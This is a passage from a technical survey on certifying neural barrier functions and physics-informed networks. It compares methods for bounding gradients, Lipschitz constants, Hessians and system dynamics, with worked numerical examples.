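After relaxing σ′, the remaining step is to bound the product of the layers' Jacobians. *RecurJac* (2018) is an early method that handles a wide range of activations. It recursively goes through the layers to compute constant lower and upper limits for each entry of the network's Jacobian over the whole region. Because the limits are constant, they don't capture how the entry changes with x.

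The ∂-CROWN method, introduced in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023), replaces these constants with linear functions of the input. Physics-informed networks, which include DeepReach networks, are trained to satisfy a differential equation. The residual measures how far a network is from satisfying its equation. It depends on the network's partial derivatives, so bounding it everywhere poses the same problem as certifying a derivative condition. Sampling can badly underestimate the largest residual. For a network that models the spread of a groundwater contaminant, the largest squared residual was 0.0011 among 10,000 random points and 21.09 among a million points. ∂-CROWN gave a proven upper bound of 21.34.

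∂-CROWN computes one partial derivative at a time, from the input forward. To differentiate by xⱼ it starts with the vector v₀ that has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and then applies

vₖ = diag(σ′(zₖ)) Wₖ vₖ₋₁

for each layer. The last vector, multiplied by the output weights, is ∂h/∂xⱼ. At every layer the verifier relaxes σ′(zₖ) and the product with vₖ₋₁. A second recursion, with σ″ in it, bounds second derivatives, which many physical equations contain but a derivative condition does not.

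A full backward pass would trace each σ′(zₖ) through all the earlier layers to the input, so the work for L layers would grow as L². ∂-CROWN stops at zₖ and uses the linear bounds on zₖ that it already computed when bounding the network's output, so the work grows linearly with L. Stopping at zₖ loses some of the cancellation between paths through the graph, so the bound on any single box may be looser.

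Eiras and colleagues compared the methods on Burgers' equation, a standard test problem from fluid dynamics, giving each method 10,000 seconds. ∂-CROWN made 130,000 splits of the domain and bounded the squared residual by 13. Full backward propagation made 19,000 splits and gave a bound of 178, while interval propagation made five million and gave a bound of 2,780. ∂-CROWN gave the lowest bound because it was fast enough to use small boxes and tight enough to benefit from them. On the problem's initial and boundary conditions, which involve no derivatives, ∂-CROWN and full backward propagation gave almost identical bounds.

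A bound of 13 is still far above 0.018, the largest value found by sampling. Eiras and colleagues point out that the residual behaves like a deeper version of the original network, and bounds loosen with depth. Two million splits reduced the bound to 0.103.

### The recursion of Vertovec and colleagues

Vertovec and colleagues adapt this idea to barrier functions. Their recursion runs from the output back to the input, so one pass yields every entry of the gradient. This suits a certificate, which has one output and several inputs. Their bounds at each stage are linear in the pre-activations of one layer, so they avoid the extra forward pass that ∂-CROWN needs.

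Their Theorem 6 states that linear bounds of the form

P x + p ≤ ∇h(x) ≤ P′ x + p′

always exist on a given region, and the proof is the algorithm. It begins with the last layer, whose Jacobian is just the output weights, and brings in one earlier layer at a time. Suppose it already has linear bounds on the product of all the later layers' Jacobians, in terms of the pre-activations of layer k + 1. To include layer k it takes three steps:

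1. It rewrites those bounds in terms of the pre-activations zₖ, using zₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁σ(zₖ) + bₖ₊₁ and the linear relaxation of σ.
2. It bounds the Jacobian of layer k, which is linear in σ′(zₖ), by relaxing σ′.
3. It multiplies the two. Each entry of the result is a sum of products, and a McCormick relaxation replaces every product with a linear bound.

At the first layer, z₁ = W₁x + b₁ turns the final bounds into linear functions of the state.

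For the second step they use two parallel lines with the slope of the chord, each shifted until it touches the curve. On [0, 1] the lower line is again 1 − 0.58z, and the upper one is 1.090 − 0.580z, almost the same as that of Li and colleagues.

In the third step, a McCormick relaxation gives two lower bounds for a product, one built from the lower limits of the factors and one from their upper limits. Both are valid, so any weighted average of them is too. Vertovec and colleagues weight the first by η, chosen between 0 and 1, and the second by 1 − η.

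The network h(x) = tanh(tanh(x)), with one neuron per layer, is small enough to work through by hand. On 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 its derivative is σ′(z₂) σ′(z₁), with z₁ = x and z₂ = tanh(x). Both factors fall as x grows, so the derivative's true minimum is 0.247, at x = 1.

The first factor satisfies σ′(z₁) ≥ 1 − 0.58x, as before. For the second factor, z₂ lies between 0 and 0.762, so the chord gives σ′(z₂) ≥ 1 − 0.541z₂. The coefficient of z₂ is negative, so writing this bound in terms of x requires an upper bound on z₂. Using tanh(x) ≤ 0.069 + 0.786x gives σ′(z₂) ≥ 0.963 − 0.426x. Multiplying the two bounds gives a minimum of 0.226 for η = 1, −0.043 for η = 0 and 0.091 for η = ½. All three are sound, but the minimum for η = 0 is negative, so it doesn't prove that h increases.

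Vertovec and colleagues fix η at ½ in all their experiments. They note that gradient ascent could tune it instead, as alpha-CROWN tunes the slopes of its lower lines. In the example, the best η recovers most of what the default loses, so tuning could matter. It would need a separate η for every product in every region.

Two formulas in the appendix of their paper hold only in some cases, and an implementation has to correct them to be sound. The first is the formula for the substitution just described. It always inserts the lower bound on the next layer's pre-activations, even when the slope multiplying them is negative. In the example, it would use tanh(x) ≥ 0.762x to get σ′(z₂) ≥ 1 − 0.412x. At x = 0.9 this supposed lower bound is 0.629, which is above the true value of 0.622. Choosing the bound by the sign of the slope fixes the error, just as ordinary bound propagation chooses by the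 sign of a weight.

The appendix's other formula bounds tanh itself on ranges that straddle zero, using the tangents at the two ends. This works for symmetric ranges but can fail for asymmetric ones. On [−0.1, 3], the tangent at the left end reaches 2.97 at z = 3, where tanh is below 1, so it isn't a lower bound. CROWN's rules for tanh avoid this problem.

### LightCROWN: exact ranges of the slope

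*Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler method called LightCROWN. For each neuron, it computes the exact smallest and largest values of σ′ over the pre-activation's range, instead of bounding σ′ with lines, and then multiplies ranges.

The derivative of tanh is easy to bound over an interval because it rises until z = 0 and falls afterwards. If the interval contains zero, the largest slope is 1. If not, the largest slope is at the end nearer to zero. The smallest slope is always at the end farther from zero. For z between 0 and 1, evaluating the derivative at both ends gives the exact range, from 0.420 to 1.

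The same idea extends to any smooth activation whose derivative has only a few turning points. On a given range, the extreme values of σ′ occur at an end or at a point where σ″ = 0. The verifier lists these points in advance, evaluates σ′ at those inside the range and at the two ends, and takes the smallest and largest results. Zhang and colleagues give Swish, the function z · sigmoid(z), as an example.

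LightCROWN then works back from the output weights with interval arithmetic. To find the lower limit of a product, it multiplies the lower limit of the running total by the smallest slope if that limit is positive, and by the largest slope if it is negative. This is correct when slopes are never negative, as with tanh and sigmoid, but the slope of Swish dips to about −0.1. If a slope lies between −0.1 and 0.5 and the running total between 1 and 2, the rule gives a lower limit of −0.1, although the product can be as low as −0.2. For such activations, the verifier has to use the smallest of the four products of end points instead.

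Zhang and colleagues state that their slope ranges are provably at least as tight as those of CROWN. For a single neuron's slope this is true, since no method can improve on the exact range. They also conclude that the final bounds on the gradient are tighter, and that does not follow. Consider

h(x) = 2 tanh(x) − ½ tanh(2x) on 0 ≤ x ≤ 1,

whose derivative is 2σ′(x) − σ′(2x). The exact slope ranges are 0.42 to 1 for the first neuron and 0.07 to 1 for the second. Interval arithmetic therefore gives a lower bound of 2 · 0.42 − 1 = −0.16. This combines the first neuron's slope at x = 1 with the second's at x = 0.

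Linear bounds express both slopes in terms of the same x. The first term is at least 2 − 1.160x. If we choose the tangent point by the rule of Li and colleagues, the second slope is at most 1.052 − 0.894x, so the difference is at least 0.948 − 0.266x. The minimum of this lower bound over the range is 0.68. An optimiser could move the tangent point to d₂, which would raise the bound's minimum to 0.77, the true minimum of the difference. The linear method therefore easily proves that h increases, which exact slope ranges fail to do.

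In the network tanh(tanh(x)), by contrast, both slopes are smallest at the same state, so multiplying their exact ranges gives the true minimum of 0.247, while the linear recursion reached at most 0.226. A verifier can therefore compute both bounds and keep the better one.

The experiments with LightCROWN also contain evidence against the general claim. On networks trained in the ordinary way for a simple car model, LightCROWN verified 86.0 percent of the boxes and the CROWN baseline verified 83.4 percent when the barrier condition had α = 0. With α = 0.1, LightCROWN verified 47.9 percent and the baseline verified 50.5 percent, so LightCROWN's bounds must have been looser on at least one box.

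Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the spread of the bounds. LightCROWN's bounds clustered just below zero, while some of the baseline's were further below. Their safe set is h ≤ 0 and the derivative needs an upper bound, so a smaller upper bound is tighter. Their explanation therefore implies that the baseline was tighter on some boxes. The reversal disappeared on networks that they trained against worst-case disturbances of the state, where LightCROWN verified at least as many boxes as the baseline in every setting.

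The baseline is also weaker than the methods above. Zhang and colleagues made it by removing the ReLU-specific parts from an existing verifier, and by their description it infers slope bounds from the relaxation of the activation's output. It does not use the direct relaxation of Li and colleagues. The tests also cover only networks with a single hidden layer. The gradients of these networks are weighted sums of slopes, with no products between layers, so the tests do not show how quickly the interval pass's bounds loosen with depth.

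### Sine networks

DeepReach and many other methods for learned reachability use sine activations because their derivatives can represent the sharp features of a value function. The derivative of sine is cosine, which is concave where it is positive and convex where it is negative. On a range where cosine keeps one sign, the verifier therefore needs only a chord and a tangent to bound it.

Longer ranges need no new theory either. Cosine is sine shifted by a quarter of a period, so Shi and colleagues' rules for sine apply to cosine once the verifier adds π/2 to both ends of the range. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial lists both functions among the supported operators. Exact slope ranges are also easy to compute, because the turning points of cosine are the multiples of π and only a few of them fall inside any given range.

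Bounding the gradient is nevertheless harder for sine networks than for tanh networks, because the derivative of tanh is always positive, while the derivative of sine is cosine, which can change sign within one box. A sine neuron can therefore reverse its contribution to the gradient as well as weaken it. As a result, LightCROWN's interval rule fails from the second hidden layer on, so the verifier has to compare all four products of the interval endpoints.

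The best weight η also depends on the range of the slopes. Suppose two slopes can each take any value from 0 to 1, which is nearly the case for tanh on wide ranges. Their smallest product is 0. The recursion of Vertovec and colleagues gives exactly 0 with η = 1, but −½ with η = ½. If the slopes are cosines that can take any value from −1 to 1, their smallest product is −1. The recursion gives exactly −1 with η = ½, but −3 with η = 1. A fixed weight of ½ therefore suits cosines that vary over this full range, but not tanh slopes.

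Another difficulty is that sine neurons never saturate. When a tanh neuron's pre-activation is far from zero across the whole box, its slope stays close to 0 and the neuron contributes almost nothing to the gradient. A sine neuron's slope keeps oscillating between −1 and 1 however large the pre-activation becomes.

High frequencies make this worse. A neuron that computes sin(30x₁) has derivative 30cos(30x₁), which goes through a full period whenever x₁ changes by 0.21. On any wider box, the cosine takes every value from −1 to 1, so its range gives the verifier no information about the state. With an output weight of 1, this neuron alone could contribute anywhere from −30 to 30 to ∂h/∂x₁. A useful bound requires boxes much narrower than 0.21 in that coordinate.

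Eiras and colleagues, Vertovec and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all tested tanh networks, so the published tests do not measure how serious this is. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers with sine activations, where GenBaB verified far fewer cases on wider networks. Those cases required bounds only on the network's output, whereas bounding the gradient also involves a cosine and a multiplication at every layer.

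## ReLU gradients and Lipschitz constants

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within each piece, every neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0, so the network's gradient is constant. The gradient changes abruptly, and only when the state crosses into another piece. The verifier therefore only has to work out which neurons can be on, with no bell-shaped or cosine activation derivatives to relax.

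### On/off factors

The chain rule looks the same as for a smooth network. With two hidden layers,

∇h(x) = wᵀ Δ₂ W₂ Δ₁ W₁,

where the diagonal matrices Δ₁ and Δ₂ contain a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Take the two-neuron network again, h = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 2.4 with z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = 2x₁ − x₂. It has one hidden layer, so Δ₁ and Δ₂ can stand for the factors of its two neurons, and the gradient is

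∇h = Δ₁ (2, 1) − Δ₂ (2, −1).

The gradient is (0, 2) where both neurons are on, (2, 1) where only the first is on, (−2, 1) where only the second is on, and (0, 0) where both are off. All four cases occur in the box where x₁ and x₂ are between −1 and 1.

The network has a kink on the line z₁ = 0, so it has no gradient there. The Clarke Jacobian replaces the gradient with the set of all weighted averages of the neighbouring pieces' gradients. For example, where z₁ = 0 and z₂ < 0, the set consists of all vectors Δ₁ (2, 1) with Δ₁ between 0 and 1. The same formula therefore covers the kinks if a neuron's factor can take any value in [0, 1] when its pre-activation is zero.

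Over a whole box, a neuron's factor is 1 if its pre-activation stays positive and 0 if it stays negative. If the neuron is unstable, the factor can be anything in [0, 1]. Both neurons in the example are unstable, so ∂h/∂x₁ = 2Δ₁ − 2Δ₂ lies between −2 and 2, and ∂h/∂x₂ = Δ₁ + Δ₂ lies between 0 and 2.

### Relaxing J·Δ

In a deeper network, the backward recursion multiplies each neuron's factor Δ by J, the derivative of h with respect to that neuron's output. J also varies, because it depends on the on/off factors of the later layers, so the verifier has to relax the product JΔ. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) derives the relaxation that linear bound propagation needs for this product.

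Suppose the verifier already knows that a ≤ J ≤ b. If a ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ JΔ ≤ J, which is linear already, and the case b ≤ 0 is the mirror image. The difficult case is a < 0 < b. Since Δ is between 0 and 1, the product lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). The upper limit is simply the ReLU of J, and the lower limit is a ReLU flipped in both directions. Replacing each with its chord gives

a (b − J) / (b − a) ≤ JΔ ≤ b (J − a) / (b − a).

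For J between −1 and 3, the lines are ¼(J − 3) and ¾(J + 1).

No other linear bounds in J can be tighter. The product can be 0 at J = −1 and 3 at J = 3, so every valid upper line must be at least that high at those two points. The line ¾(J + 1) equals these values at both points, and because the bounds are straight lines, every other valid upper line is at least as high between them too. The same argument applies to the lower line, with the values −1 at J = −1 and 0 at J = 3.

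The result also follows from the McCormick relaxation. For this range of J, the two McCormick lower bounds on JΔ are −Δ and J + 3Δ − 3. Weighting them by η and 1 − η with η = ¾ cancels the terms in Δ and leaves ¼(J − 3). Vertovec and colleagues use a fixed weight of ½ for smooth networks, which here would give ½(J − 3) after minimising over Δ. At J = −1 that bound is −2, while the true minimum of JΔ is −1.

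RecurJac, the earlier recursive method, uses constants instead of sloped lines in the difficult case, here −1 ≤ JΔ ≤ 3. Because a constant is a line with slope zero, Shi and colleagues could prove that RecurJac is a special case of their framework, with interval bounds in place of sloped ones. The gap between the constants is 4 everywhere, while the gap between the sloped lines grows from 1 to 3 and averages 2. Using constants also removes J from the bound, so contributions from later layers can no longer cancel. RecurJac loses this dependence on J even at many neurons whose factor is known to be 0 or 1, where no relaxation is necessary.

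Neither method relates Δ to the state, so the final gradient bounds are constant over the box. Shrinking the box helps only when it makes more neurons stable. The verifier can also split on an unstable neuron. Shi and colleagues choose this neuron using the area between its two lines, ½(b − a)², multiplied by its coefficient in the final bound.

### From gradient bounds to Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a function can change:

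|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L d, where d is the largest difference between x and y in any coordinate.

On a box, the largest value of |∂h/∂x₁| + … + |∂h/∂xₙ| is a Lipschitz constant of h in the ℓ∞ norm, because h can't change faster than this along the straight line between two states. Conversely, if L is any Lipschitz constant of h in this norm, the sum is at most L at every state inside the box where the gradient exists. For a ReLU network, the same holds with the Clarke Jacobian in place of the gradient.

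The crudest method multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, which for this choice of distance are their largest row sums of absolute values. In the two-neuron network these norms are 3 for the hidden layer and 2 for the output, so L = 6. Adding the bounds on the separate gradient entries gives L = 2 + 2 = 4. Splitting on z₁ gives the exact value, L = 3. If the first neuron is on, the gradient is (2 − 2Δ₂, 1 + Δ₂), and the absolute values of its entries add up to 3 − Δ₂. If it is off, the gradient is (−2Δ₂, Δ₂), and the absolute values add up to 3Δ₂. Neither sum exceeds 3, and the piece with gradient (2, 1) reaches it.

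Shi and colleagues compared methods in the same way on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with 20 neurons in each hidden layer. Over small regions around 100 images, multiplying the layer norms gave an average bound of L = 3,257, RecurJac gave 1,091, and their own relaxation gave 688. Branching for up to a minute lowered this to 397. An exact mixed-integer solver had not finished after two minutes, and its bound at that point was 14,219, worse than multiplying the norms.

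RecurJac's looseness compounds with depth. On a network with eight layers of 32 neurons, it gave a Lipschitz bound of 195, again worse than the layer norms (181), while the sloped lines gave 36. But on an image classifier with four convolutional layers, even the sloped lines gave a bound of about a million.

These regions were small, but control problems need wide boxes. Shi and colleagues also varied the width on a three-layer network with a 16-dimensional input. At a radius of 0.01, RecurJac and the newer method both matched the exact value of 15.5. At 0.2, RecurJac gave 65 and the newer method gave 40, or 33 with branching. The bound from the layer norms, which holds for every input, was also 33 and took almost no computation. On wide boxes a local method can therefore lose all its advantage, so a verifier should also compute the global bound and keep the smaller of the two.

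The same paper also tests whether a network's predicted income always rises with a given feature while the others stay fixed. This test is much closer to a derivative condition and requires a positive lower bound on one gradient entry. For working hours, the new bounds proved the property for 98 of 100 people and RecurJac for 95. For age, the figures were 40 and 32.

Later work has mostly sought Lipschitz constants in the Euclidean distance, which Shi and colleagues left open. The standard tool is LipSDP, which encodes the range of every activation's slope in one large matrix inequality. It is accurate but scales badly with depth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits the inequality into a sequence of small problems, one per layer, so computation grows linearly with depth. It also narrows each neuron's slope range to the values possible on the region. On very small regions,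 its bounds come close to the norm of the gradient at the centre.

CLEVER instead estimates the Lipschitz constant by extrapolating from sampled slopes with extreme-value statistics. According to the overview *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), the method scales well and its estimates are often close to the true value, but it gives no formal certificate.

A Lipschitz constant of h also can't prove that h rises along the motion. It limits the gradient's size but not its direction, so it implies at most that ∇h · f ≥ −L · max |fᵢ|, a lower bound that is never positive. The useful quantity is the Lipschitz constant of the derivative ∇h · f.

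### The grid test

Divide the region into square cells and evaluate the derivative at the centre c of each. If the cell's half-width is r, no coordinate of any state in the cell differs from the centre's by more than r, so

∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ ∇h(c) · f(c) − L r  for every x in the cell,

where L is now a Lipschitz constant of ∇h · f. One sample therefore proves the whole cell if its margin, the amount by which the derivative at c exceeds the required value, is greater than L r.

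To find L, compare the derivative at two states x and y:

∇h(x) · f(x) − ∇h(y) · f(y) = ∇h(x) · (f(x) − f(y)) + (∇h(x) − ∇h(y)) · f(y).

The first term on the right accounts for the change in the dynamics, and the second for the change in the gradient. Bounding both gives

L = G K + M F.

G bounds the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and K is a Lipschitz constant shared by all the velocities fᵢ. M limits how fast any gradient entry can change, and F bounds the sum of the absolute velocities. If the condition includes the term αh, the verifier adds αG to L, since G is a Lipschitz constant of h.

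In the running example the gradient is (−x₁, −x₂) and the dynamics are (x₂, −x₁ − x₂), on the square where both coordinates are between 0.5 and 1.5. Then G = 3, K = 2, M = 1 and F = 1.5 + 3 = 4.5, so

L = 3 · 2 + 1 · 4.5 = 10.5.

The derivative is x₂², whose slope is at most 3, so the true Lipschitz constant is 3. The formula overestimates the constant because it adds magnitudes and ignores signs. The change in the dynamics contributes (x₂, x₂ − x₁) to the slope of the derivative, and the change in the gradient contributes (−x₂, x₁ + x₂). The other terms cancel when these are added, leaving (0, 2x₂).

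With 19 cells per side, r = 1/38. The lowest centres have x₂ = 0.526, where the derivative is 0.2770. This slightly exceeds L r = 0.2763, so the test succeeds. With 18 cells per side it fails, so the proof requires 19² = 361 samples. With the true constant of 3, four cells per side, or 16 samples, are enough.

The same calculation shows when the million samples in the opening example prove the condition. With a spacing of 0.001, r is 0.0005. Since L = 10.5, L r is about 0.005, far below the smallest sampled derivative of 0.25, so the samples and this bound together prove the condition for h. For the altered function h + δ sin(x₁/δ), the derivative x₂² + x₂ cos(x₁/δ) has slopes as large as x₂/δ, and multiplying by r gives πx₂. The sampled values x₂² + x₂ are at most 2.5x₂ on the square, which is less than πx₂, so every cell correctly fails the test.

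The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and a loose L makes it grow faster. In six dimensions, an L that requires 19 cells per side leads to 47 million samples, while one that requires 4 per side leads to 4,096. A verifier needs far fewer samples if it computes L separately for each cell and splits only the cells that fail, but the growth is still exponential. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports exponential growth for a related test with random samples, even though a discrete-time condition involves no gradient. The test's guarantee also holds only with a stated confidence.

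The test is still used where the quantity to bound is simpler. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) applies it to the surfaces where a system switches between its original barrier certificate and a locally repaired one. There the test only has to bound the values of the two certificates, so it needs their own Lipschitz constants but no gradient.

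### Bounds on the Hessian

For a derivative condition, M is the hardest of the four constants to obtain. It limits how fast the gradient of h changes. The gradient's rates of change are the second derivatives of h, which form a matrix called the Hessian. Any bound on the absolute row sums of the Hessian over the box can serve as M.

With one hidden layer,

∂²h/∂xⱼ∂xₖ = Σ wᵢ σ″(zᵢ) Wᵢⱼ Wᵢₖ,

so the only nonlinear part is σ″. For tanh, |σ″| never exceeds 4/(3√3), about 0.77. Each entry of the first-layer weights appears in a product with another from the same row, so doubling these weights can quadruple M. This is particularly bad for sine networks: the second derivative of sin(30x₁) can reach 900.

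In deeper networks, each layer adds a term to the Hessian in which the Jacobian from the input to that layer appears twice. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) therefore builds its Hessian bound on a fast method for Lipschitz constants. The method splits each activation into a straight line and a remainder. If the activation's slope lies between 0 and 1, subtracting the line ½z leaves a remainder whose slope lies between −½ and ½. The straight lines combine into a single matrix, so their contributions can cancel, and the cruder product of norms applies only to the remainder. In the two-neuron network, the lines contribute 1 and the remainder contributes 3, which gives L = 4, compared with 6 from the layer norms.

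Sharifi and Fazlyab use Hessian bounds mainly to bound a network's output. They expand the network around the centre of the region, using its exact gradient there, and bound the remainder with the Hessian. The error of this bound shrinks with the square of the region's width, while the error of a plain Lipschitz bound shrinks only in proportion to the width, so the expansion is tighter on small enough regions.

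The same idea would make the grid test much more efficient. In the running example, expanding x₂² around each cell's centre, using its exact slope there, proves the condition with four cells. But for a network, expanding ∇h · f this way requires bounds on the third derivatives of h.

A ReLU network's gradient has no finite Lipschitz constant M on any box where it jumps. On such a box, the grid test can still bound h, but not its derivative.

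### Checking a ReLU network piece by piece

The flat pieces make an exact method possible. On each piece, h(x) = w · x + b with w constant, so the gradient needs no bound and the derivative along the motion, w · f(x), is a sum of the velocities with fixed weights. Other verifiers for ReLU barriers keep the pieces together and symbolically bound the product of the varying gradient and f(x). To prove that the safe set is invariant, it is enough to check that w · f(x) ≥ 0 on the part of the boundary h = 0 inside each piece it passes through.

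On the whole plane, with the dynamics of the running example, the two-neuron network's boundary consists of two half-lines that meet at (0.6, −1.2). On one half-line, only the second neuron is on and w = (−2, 1). There w · f = −x₁ − 3x₂ = 7.2 − 7x₁ with x₁ ≤ 0.6, so the derivative is at least 3 and the condition holds. On the other half-line, both neurons are on, w = (0, 2) and x₂ = −1.2, so w · f = 2.4 − 2x₁. The derivative is therefore negative whenever x₁ > 1.2. At (2, −1.2), for instance, it is −1.6 and the system leaves the set.

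The usual theorem about derivative conditions assumes that h has a continuous gradient, so using such a condition at the kinks of a ReLU network needs a separate justification. Setting the ReLU's slope at zero to 0 or 1 does not provide that justification.

*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) gives exact conditions for networks of this kind, including where pieces meet. At those points, some control must steer the motion into one of the neighbouring pieces without lowering h. The algorithm first divides the state space into boxes and uses auto_LiRPA to discard those where h cannot be zero. In the remaining boxes, it uses interval bounds to find the unstable neurons and lists the possible on/off patterns. Linear programs remove the patterns that never reach the boundary. A nonlinear program then checks every remaining piece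 and every intersection of pieces.

For a two-dimensional system and a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, this took about ten minutes, while the solvers dReal and Z3 had not finished after three hours. On the smallest network in the comparison, with 20 neurons, dReal was slightly faster. The number of pieces grows quickly with the state dimension, which Zhang and colleagues found to matter more than any other factor. A three-dimensional obstacle-avoidance problem with two layers of 64 neurons had 6,545 boundary pieces. It took more than three hours, and all but 18 seconds of that was spent finding the pieces. In a six-dimensional spacecraft problem, a network with only 32 neurons per layer had more than 207,000 pieces.

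Finding the pieces takes most of the time, so one remedy is to train networks with fewer pieces. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds a training penalty for differences between the on/off patterns of nearby boundary states. On the spacecraft problem, with four layers of eight neurons, the penalty reduced the number of boundary pieces from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking the safe region that the network covers. The SEEV verifier also searches more efficiently. It starts from one boundary piece, moves to its neighbours by switching one neuron at a time, and tries simple sufficient checks before the full nonlinear program. It verified an eight-dimensional system with four layers of 16 neurons in 22 seconds, while the 2023 method had not finished after three hours.

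In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) removed the check on intersections for systems whose controller is already fixed. They proved that the safe set is invariant exactly when w · f ≥ 0 holds on the boundary part of each piece that the boundary runs through or touches along a whole face. The theorem assumes a well-behaved safe set, for instance one with no isolated points or thin spikes. If n pieces meet at one point, the earlier condition may require checking up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of them, while the new one needs at most n separate checks.

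Because the condition is exact, it can also disprove a certificate. Ren and colleagues tested 24 trained networks on four systems and found 17 valid and seven invalid. The 2023 method verified five of the 24 and ran out of memory on several others. It was also slower in every case but one, a two-dimensional system with a single layer of 128 neurons, where it took 198 seconds and the new method took 205.

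The mathematical condition is exact, but the computation that checks it may not be. With nonlinear dynamics, w · f can have several local minima on a piece, and an ordinary optimiser may miss the lowest. Ren and colleagues point out that the 2023 results are reliable only if the solver found the true minimum every time. They use an optimiser to look for violations and then dReal for the proof, which avoids this problem but can leave a certificate undecided. With linear dynamics, each check is a linear program, so any local minimum is also the global minimum.

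The piece-by-piece search in both newer methods also follows a connected boundary. If the boundary has several separate parts, one run covers only the part it starts on. Either the search must be repeated for each part, or the proof must be limited to the connected region that contains the initial states.

The number of pieces still limits the size of the problems. Ren and colleagues needed more than eight and a half hours for a six-dimensional system with two hidden layers of 12 neurons, and 13 minutes for a two-dimensional one with two layers of 96. They did not compare their method with SEEV. SEEV's times are much shorter, but they come from different systems and partly from networks trained to have few pieces. Networks with smooth activations such as tanh have no linear pieces to enumerate, and Zhang, Gao and colleagues describe exact verification of these networks as an open problem.

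## Bounding the dynamics, the control and the disturbance

Besides the gradient, the verifier needs a lower and an upper bound on each of the n entries of the velocity f over the same box. For most systems f is a short formula from physics, which is much easier to bound than a network. But the formula may only approximate the real system, and its inputs usually include a control, which the system can choose, and a disturbance, which the system has to withstand whatever its value.

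### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic evaluates a formula with ranges in place of numbers. To add two ranges, it adds their lower limits together and their upper limits together. To multiply them, it takes the smallest and largest of the four products of their limits. For a sine, it evaluates the function at both ends of the range and checks whether a peak or trough lies between them.

Take a pendulum with friction,

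f(x) = (x₂, −sin x₁ − x₂),

where x₁ is the angle and x₂ the angular velocity. This is the running example with sin x₁ in place of x₁. On the square where both coordinates are between 0.5 and 1.5, sin x₁ lies between 0.4794 and 0.9975. The second entry of f therefore lies between −0.9975 − 1.5 = −2.4975 and −0.4794 − 0.5 = −0.9794. The pendulum reaches both values (up to rounding) at corners of the square, so these bounds are tight.

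Interval arithmetic is exact here because each variable occurs only once in the formula. If a variable occurs twice, interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent. For x between 0 and 1, it bounds x − x by −1 and 1, although the true value is always 0.

Real models have the same problem. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) studies a model of a steam-engine governor that contains the product sin x cos x. For x between 0.5 and 1.5, interval arithmetic puts this product between 0.03 and 0.88. The upper limit is the sine at x = 1.5 times the cosine at x = 0.5. The paper rewrites the product as ½ sin 2x, in which x occurs only once, so interval arithmetic gives the true range, 0.07 to 0.5.

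Such identities are not always available. In the cart-pole model that Vertovec and colleagues use as a benchmark, the pole's angle appears in several sines and cosines, in both the numerator and denominator of the acceleration. The verifier then needs a method that tracks how these terms vary together.

### The mean-value form

By the mean-value theorem, a differentiable function of one variable satisfies

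f(x) = f(c) + f′(ξ) (x − c)

for some ξ between x and the centre c of the box. The verifier doesn't know ξ, but it can bound f′ over the whole box with interval arithmetic. With several variables, there is one such term for each partial derivative.

The derivative of sin x cos x is cos 2x. For x between 0.9 and 1.1, cos 2x lies between −0.589 and −0.227, so the function stays within 0.059 of 0.455, its value at the centre. This gives a range of width 0.118, compared with 0.199 from plain interval arithmetic on sin x cos x and a true width of 0.083.

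On the wider range from 0.5 to 1.5, the mean-value form gives a looser range, −0.04 to 0.95, than interval arithmetic, which gives 0.03 to 0.88. As a box shrinks, the excess width of interval arithmetic falls in proportion to the box's width, while that of the mean-value form falls with the square of the width. The mean-value form therefore gives tighter bounds only on small enough boxes, and a verifier can compute both ranges and keep their intersection.

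### Taylor expansions with a guaranteed remainder

The slope in the mean-value form varies over the box. Linear bound propagation works better with a fixed slope, which a first-order Taylor expansion provides:

f(x) = f(c) + f′(c) (x − c) + R(x),  with R(x) = ½ f″(ξ) (x − c)².

This is Lagrange's form of the remainder R. A bound on f″ over the box gives a bound on R, and adding the lower and upper bounds on R to the linear part gives two parallel lines that enclose f. Vertovec and colleagues bound their dynamics this way.

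For sin x on [0.5, 1.5], the centre is 1 and the linear part is 0.8415 + 0.5403(x − 1). The second derivative is −sin x, whose size is at most 0.9975 on this interval, and x is at most 0.5 from the centre, so the remainder is at most ½ · 0.9975 · 0.25 = 0.1247 in size.

Mathiesen and colleagues tighten this bound by using the sign of the curvature. Sine is concave on this range, so it lies below its tangent and R is never positive. R is also lowest at one end of the range, where the verifier can compute it. R is −0.092 at the left end and −0.114 at the right, so it lies between −0.1142 and 0, with the lower bound rounded away from zero.

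The table compares these bounds with the chord and tangent that CROWN-style methods use for a concave piece of a curve. All limits are rounded outward.

| Bounds on sin x for x from 0.5 to 1.5 | Lower | Upper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.4794 | 0.9975 | 0.518 |
| Taylor, Lagrange bound on both sides | 0.1764 + 0.5403x | 0.4259 + 0.5404x | 0.249 |
| Taylor, using concavity | 0.1870 + 0.5403x | 0.3012 + 0.5404x | 0.114 |
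| Chord and tangent | 0.2203 + 0.5180x | 0.3012 + 0.5404x | 0.092 to 0.114 |

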